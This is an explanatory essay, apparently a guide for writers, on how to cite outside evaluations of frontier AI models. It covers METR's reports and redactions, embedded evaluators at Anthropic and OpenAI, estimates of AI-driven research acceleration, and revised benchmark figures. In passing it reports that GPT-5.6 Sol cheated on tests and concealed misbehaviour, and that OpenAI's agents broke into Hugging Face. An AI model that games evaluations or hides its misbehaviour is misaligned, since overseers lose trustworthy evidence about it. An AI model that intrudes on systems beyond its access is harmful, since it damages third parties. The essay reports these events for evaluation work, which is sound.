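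A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also described an imbalance of power, and possible conflicts of interest, between evaluators and the companies they assess. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what future assessments must disclose. Its admissions about its terms shouldn't count against it in comparisons with evaluators that don't describe theirs at all.

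### Results that the developer publishes

Outside evaluators don't always publish their own findings. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed several possible arrangements in a survey about developers' safety practices. An evaluator might publish freely after the model's release, or only after the company had reviewed the text. Or the company might publish the findings itself, sometimes after promising to print an independently written report without redactions.

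Some results from the UK's AI Security Institute have reached the public through developers' system cards, such as its unfavourable findings about Mythos 5. A passage in a system card gives readers less evidence to judge by than METR's notes do. Even when the findings are unfavourable, the passage alone doesn't show whether the developer included everything the institute found. The institute could make this clear in a redaction summary statement of a sentence or two. Because the institute is part of the British government, officials may also learn things from its tests that the public doesn't. That could make the tests useful for policy, but writers can't cite results that only officials have seen.

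### Evaluators inside the companies

Better disclosure rules don't help with evidence that the evaluator never sees. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that it had only learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

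An embedded evaluator has such access, and works with a company's staff, systems and documents almost as an employee would. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued for embedding evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, and Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

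That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so. More than 100 people soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. They should also be open about their methods, access and terms. Each company should have several evaluators, who should be free to say where they disagree. A few days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

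Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and a level of access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may ask them to remove a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

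Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need its permission. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they may not, for example, hold its shares or take its funding. It has also approached Accenture, Faculty and Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A phrase such as "independently evaluated by Anthropic's outside assessors" could refer to very different arrangements, so a writer should name the evaluator and its level of access.

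Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas METR is there with Anthropic's agreement. Even a company without a veto can decline to renew such an arrangement, which gives the evaluator some reason to stay on good terms with it.

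OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms that have emerged are less generous than Anthropic's terms for METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Transluce gets only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to the same article. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article draws on announcements by the assessors and OpenAI.

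METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

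Apollo's terms specify what happens when it and OpenAI disagree about disclosure. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess.

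If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI control over testimony that might embarrass it. If an employee told Apollo about a problem that left no trace in the records, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

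Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He seems right on the terms published so far, though OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the programme may still meet it. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. That could be very useful to OpenAI, but it is different from informing the public.

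### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) less than two weeks after Altman's pledge. Its title is correct, because a company can give evaluators desks, laptops and thousands of files without anyone learning whether its models are safe.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how this can happen. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered these much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. They needed more time or better tools, because more access would have given them more to read.

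Another difficulty is that nobody quite knows what to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that a test result means much outside the test setting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She worries that the talk of auditing is premature.

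Letting evaluators say that a company removed evidence helps readers even when that evidence stays secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a main conclusion depends heavily on removed evidence in 30 of every 100 evaluation reports. If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers have to treat every report as having a 30% chance of this problem. If evaluators can mention them and do so in 24 of the 30 cases, readers know to treat those 24 reports with caution, and only six of the other 76, or about 8%, have the problem.

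A note about missing evidence doesn't tell readers what the evidence was, so they still can't check the conclusion. Evaluators also can't describe gaps they don't know about. If OpenAI doesn't let Apollo speak to an employee who has seen a problem, Apollo may never find out that it should have asked. Apollo could warn readers that OpenAI chose the interviewees, but it couldn't use a redaction summary statement to list what OpenAI never showed it.

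Neither side of this argument gives a reason to dismiss embedded evaluators. The Brookings title implies that "METR has employee-level access" describes an office arrangement and supports no claim about a model, though METR's work with that access might. When METR reports, readers will need to know which tests it ran, and its notes on redaction will help them judge whether the published evidence is enough.

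### What a writer can claim from such a report

Anyone can check that METR called a risk low by reading its report. A writer who states that the risk actually was low relies on METR's competence and the terms under which it worked, and should therefore describe those terms.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR did not consider its own time-horizon measurements robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems. On that basis, it did not believe that the model had reached the level OpenAI calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement. A fair summary would therefore be "METR judged in June 2026, partly from scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication."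 It would be misleading to write that independent tests showed the model to be below the Critical level.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so a writer should say that METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, not that it "tested" the models. A writer who cites the Frontier Risk Report should name the four companies and give the period, 16 February to 16 March 2026, since newer models may behave differently. The writer also shouldn't say that the companies redacted nothing, because METR said only that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions.

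Unfavourable findings are also easier to trust than favourable ones. A company with a veto has more reason to use it against bad news than good, so it may have removed the worst parts of a favourable report. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR reported that the model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI approved the text anyway. A writer can cite those observations with more confidence than the reassuring parts of the same report, although both rest on METR's account of what it saw.

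## A conclusion whose main evidence was withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from using AI in its own research. METR published the assessment on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. But Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

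The question is important because if AI speeds up the work on the next model, that model arrives sooner and may speed up the work again, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. METR is concerned that extreme and risky abilities could then appear suddenly.

### What METR measured

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the material it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code written, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data, so METR depended on the company for some of the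 analysis as well as the data.

The most visible evidence is a trend in benchmark scores, as measured by the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate includes models that no outsider can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training runs finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR had data on newer models.

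METR's overall conclusion draws on more than this trend. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. (A task is well specified if a program or a language model can grade the answer.) They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The team still had substantial disagreements, so "METR concluded" refers to a majority view.

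The range from 1.5 to 2.8 covers statistical noise in the benchmark trend, assuming METR analysed it correctly. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's informal judgement of how far off it might be for any reason, including a poor choice of method. The two are easy to confuse, and Mowshowitz labels the second a confidence interval.

METR also says its estimate may be too high, because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which makes later progress look faster by comparison. METR adds that the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

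### What readers can check

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much more informative than a general note that a company removed something. The public argument has five main steps, and readers can check each to a different extent.

| Step in the argument | What readers have | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The estimate, its interval, and data points for unreleased models | The scores of the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test |
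| The faster pace is lasting, not a single jump | The same trend, and METR's report that other methods gave similar results | Redacted evidence that made METR take the doubling more seriously |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause it | METR's statement that it is confident of this | The detailed figures on compute |
| AI now causes most of it | Some interview evidence, and the timing | Most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of about 80% |
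| No major bottleneck is likely within 12 months | METR's statement, with a warning that its view changed several times | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Outsiders can get furthest with the first step, because they can test the released models themselves. These don't settle the matter, however. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. On the other hand, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

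The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez also cites, makes the best objection to the second step. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. Ord argues that once this gain is accounted for, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. That figure is just below METR's confidence interval but just inside its informal range, which allows for errors in method as well as statistical noise.

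Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores are the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be right, but it doesn't help a reader choose between 1.4 and 1.9. Ord's objection is about the effect of one large training run, and METR says that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. To judge whether METR fully answers the objection, a reader would need to know how much compute each model took and when, and METR had far better data on this than its readers do.

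### Why the 80% is harder to support

The claim that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration has the weakest public support. One argument for it is timing, since the acceleration seems to have started around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this argument. The 80% figure refers to the situation a year later. Rodriguez reports that causes such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is reasonable, but readers can't see most of the data behind it.

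In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

A hypothetical example illustrates the second point. Suppose a project takes ten weeks without AI, with five weeks spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast and five spent waiting for experiments to run. With AI, the work takes about three days but the waiting still takes five weeks, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

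The same distinction applies to a note by METR's Thomas Kwa. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming code quality had not changed. He said others at METR disagreed. Even if he is right, researchers' output could double without the models improving twice as fast.

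METR was at least consistent in discounting surveys. In May, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind that conclusion for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In November, it gave little weight to surveys that indicated a large speed-up.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic reaches it when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's headline figure also concerns a doubling, so the two are easy to confuse.

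| | METR's headline estimate | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is doubling | The rate at which models improve on well-specified tasks | The rate of progress in Anthropic's research |
| Causes that count | All of them | AI |
| Purpose | To describe the current pace | To give warning that stronger safeguards are due |

Taken literally, METR's central figures put AI's contribution a little below the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone gives a factor of

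1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

For AI's share to reach 2, the total would have to be 2.25, which is well within METR's range. So a writer could accept METR's estimate and still reasonably doubt that Anthropic had crossed its line. This calculation is rough because both inputs are very uncertain and causes of faster research don't simply add up. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not speaking for the project team, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the line.

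The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, doesn't contradict METR's figure either. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5, which is compatible with 1.7, 1.9 or even 3. A writer who left out "at least" would make the card appear to disagree with METR.

The risk report Anthropic had published a month earlier, in August, was more certain than the private version METR read, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators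 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about this. Anthropic's sentence was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But if such an estimate could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, the chance that the true value is above 2 is nearly one in two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance somewhat, but not enough to justify omitting the uncertainty. Readers of the public version couldn't know how close the estimate was to 2.

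METR addressed this in a companion review of the same report, also published on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Scripps News, METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The risk can be low even after the threshold is crossed, because the threshold is meant to give Anthropic time to prepare and can be reached well before its models could cause a catastrophe. It would therefore be wrong to write that METR found Anthropic's models dangerous in July.

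Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research, which it lists among the changes to its policy since the previous risk report. In a commentary on that report, Mowshowitz notes that the company had replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but because the definitions changed, a writer who says Anthropic "crossed its threshold" should specify which version.

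According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in its latest filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications. The filing supports METR's view of the trend, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 1.9 or show whether the July models had crossed the line.

### The argument over the redactions

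Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off, said that Anthropic was still weighing it, and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

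The second reason is serious. If Anthropic has found a particularly good way to use AI in training, explaining the evidence publicly could reveal it to every competitor. This also explains why the redactions weaken some steps much more than others. Anthropic can publish a trend in scores without revealing how it achieved them, but it can't easily show that AI caused 80% of the acceleration without describing what the AI did.

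Commercial secrecy is a weaker justification for withholding evidence than safety, because it serves the company whether or not it serves anyone else. Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering later in November that might be the largest ever. Both reasons apply to much of the same evidence, and outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic would have removed for safety alone.

The share sale also makes it hard to say whether METR's finding is favourable to Anthropic. A doubling of progress may please investors and alarm people who worry about safety, so the rule of thumb that unfavourable findings are easier to trust helps little here. Anthropic did let METR publish the criticism of its August report, which is some evidence that it was not removing findings just because they were embarrassing.

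The critics mostly wanted more disclosure and did not reject METR's conclusions. Brinsa objected that the public had received the conclusions without the evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and although he would have preferred fewer redactions, he was willing to accept them in exchange for it. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought Congress should ask for METR's full report.

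That suggestion offers a way around part of McCandlish's trade-off. A second qualified group could read METR's existing full report, which is about 100 pages, under a confidentiality agreement. It could then publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the 80%, whether Ord's objection still stands, and how wide the range should be. Competitors would learn very little from such a statement. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single team that disagreed internally and worked with data from one company.

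A second review might not give a firmer answer. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Publishing all the evidence would have let more people try to interpret it, and some of them might have reached a view closer to Ord's.

### What a writer could say about it

The available evidence fully supports this account of the finding: "In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative." Readers can check every part of this against METR's report. They learn what METR thought and how far they can test it, without the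 writer claiming that METR was right.

Several shorter versions overstate the conclusion. One heading in Rodriguez's article, "AI is now building AI twice as fast", applies a finding about one company to the whole field and attributes the entire acceleration to AI, although the article explains most of the caveats. "METR showed that Anthropic has achieved recursive self-improvement" would be worse, because METR wrote that AI can't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this.

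Omitting the word "faster" would also change METR's claim about computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not say that compute had stopped mattering. If a company increases its compute at a steady rate for three years, the increase can drive much of its progress throughout without explaining why progress sped up in the third year.

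A sourcing rule that accepted only evidence readers can check would have excluded METR's conclusion. It would also have excluded Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which relied on private data too. Readers would have had only the scores of released models, and many would have concluded that Mythos was an unusually large step and that nothing else had changed.

People seldom apply such a rule evenly, because a developer's own report looks like an ordinary published source. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the company's August claim, accurately attributed, on the day it reported the news. An editor who accepted that claim but rejected METR's report for its redactions would have kept the less informative of two uncheckable claims. Readers would have kept believing that Anthropic was safely below its line until the company announced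 that it had crossed it.

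## How reports deal with results that change

Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research went out of date because its models kept improving. A citation can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed, because a tester may find a mistake in the analysis, answer key or scoring and publish a new figure. Everyone who copied the old figure then has a claim that its source no longer supports, and many of them will never hear about the change.

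### METR's two revisions of its time horizons

METR's time horizons are a good example because METR documents its changes unusually well. The values appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates when it has new measurements. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human and runs the model on it six times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, *t*:

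log-odds of success = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are zero, meaning a 50% chance of success, when a task is exactly as long as the horizon.

In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It also altered or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy loopholes, and moved its tests to different software. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose 56%, from about 137 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. METR noted that the new values mostly lay within the confidence intervals it had reported for the old ones.

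Still, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old values, so a writer who compares one of the 14 with one of the other 19 is mixing two scales. This is easy to do, since an FAQ answer on METR's own page still gave GPT-5's old value of 2 hours 17 minutes in May 2026, when version 1.1 was already the current series.

The second revision, on 3 March, changed the curve by correcting METR's mistake with regularization, a penalty used to stop a fitted curve from following the data too closely. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

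An example with invented numbers shows how a small error in the curve can change the estimate so much. Suppose a model succeeds on 88% of two-hour tasks, which is log-odds of about 2, and the log-odds fall by 1 each time the task length doubles. The curve then reaches 50% after two doublings, at 8 hours. If the penalty makes the curve slightly too flat, so that the log-odds fall by only 0.9 per doubling, the estimate rises to 9.3 hours. A weaker model has a mix of successes and failures across many short tasks, so the data determine the 50% point directly and the steepness matters much less.

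Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been on the page for 11 days when METR made this correction. Its time horizon in April was about 12 hours. If the correction had lowered its horizon by the full 20%, the earlier value would have been about 15 hours, and a journalist who quoted METR accurately in February would have reported a figure about three hours too high.

More revisions may follow, because METR publishes its data and code and others have begun to reanalyse them. METR treats the average time of the humans who finished a task as its exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that accounting for the humans who failed raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling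 time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The author is pseudonymous and had AI write nearly all the code, but the code is public. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too.

The trend therefore seems safer to cite than any single time horizon, as long as the writer states the period it covers. METR calculated from its January table that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019.

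Some doublings of a model's time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is constant. The statistician William Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

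### Faulty questions and faulty answer keys

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. This was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Three months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, solving all but one of the problems.

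Saying that scores rose from 5% to 97.6% compares two different tests, but the correction explains very little of the rise. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and every fault caused a right answer to be marked wrong, which is surely too pessimistic, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. The same faults would have affected a strong model's score far more, because even a perfect model could have scored only 58%. A faulty test can therefore be roughly accurate for years and become badly misleading as models improve.

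In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The audit covered the 138 problems that models often failed, which are 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these (82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

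Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so no simple adjustment can correct an old score. GPT-5's 74.9% on this benchmark is still the share of problems whose tests it passed, but it is now weaker evidence of how well GPT-5 can program. A score well above 84% would be odd, because the model would have to pass tests that reject correct solutions, for example by remembering the original fix.

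OpenAI later also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, so writers who had switched to it because of the audit had to switch again.

### A launch score that changed afterwards

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score of any frontier model in its paper was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the paper's April revision, the best score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The March version therefore supports the claim that Google's model did best at launch, but the April version, which has the same title, contradicts it.

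A difference of 0.13 percentage points has a large effect on a ratio, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the models could play the games. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September is 169 times the March figure but only 125 times the April one. The two tests may not have been comparable anyway, given the argument over harnesses.

This case also qualifies Iacono's point that a dated score stays true. ARC Prize's revised results contradict the statement "The best score in March 2026 was 0.37%", but "ARC Prize reported in March 2026 that the best score was 0.37%" remains true.

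### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three different horizons from the same runs, because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness, and had to decide how to score the cheating.

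| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have been able to solve some of these tasks honestly |
| Not at all (METR discarded the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several of the most informative long tasks have no data left |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

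The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, which suggests that the data barely constrain the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It added that the amount of cheating can depend on its own prompts and on the exact wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have changed all three.

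One article could therefore give GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11 hours and another 270 hours, and both could link to METR. The standard method is the sensible default because it matches how METR scored other models, but "METR measured 11.3 hours" is misleading without the rule for cheating and METR's own doubts. METR made similar decisions for its other values. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The choice of rule probably matters much less for models that cheat less.

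### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To find a model's limit, a tester needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that models failed. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was about twice the one for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee thought the data could not show whether the acceleration was real. David Rein of METR insisted on Twitter that the group meant its warnings about noise.

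METR (2026) described its new suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, within weeks of releasing it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the range the suite could measure reliably. METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. In May METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Dropping "at least" from the 16-hour figure turns a lower bound into an estimate.

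METR responded to the shortage on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work that matters for speeding up AI research. They added tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

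On tasks with checkable answers, the trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The sentence gives no success rate or confidence interval, so it is a poor substitute for METR's own text. It also invites the common misreading that a time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own, which METR (2026) had warned against in January. A model with a one-week horizon might finish a task of that length in an afternoon, or fail it half the time.

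Kinniment and colleagues express their doubts in their title, which says that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They include a section of robustness checks, and appendices on how they estimated task difficulty and on diagnostics for the horizons. Fithian had recommended in October that readers interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots. This is better than relying on a single number with an interval, because the interval accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of tasks.

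Judgement tasks are less likely to run out, since nobody has to write a perfect answer in advance, but their results depend on the judges. If METR hired different researchers to assess the models' test designs, some scores might change, and no software could settle which researchers were right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed the change and said that much more work was needed.

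Others doubt that longer benchmark tasks help much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on how AI performs in real research at AI developers. At a success rate of 80%, AI managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the difference comes from the human baseline, because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while the companies' own experts would be much faster.

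OpenAI published its data in September and revised the method in November. Naam then raised the result to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. "AI can do 16 minutes of real research at OpenAI" is therefore Naam's adjusted estimate, and it is wrong to credit the figure to OpenAI.

### Models that change or disappear

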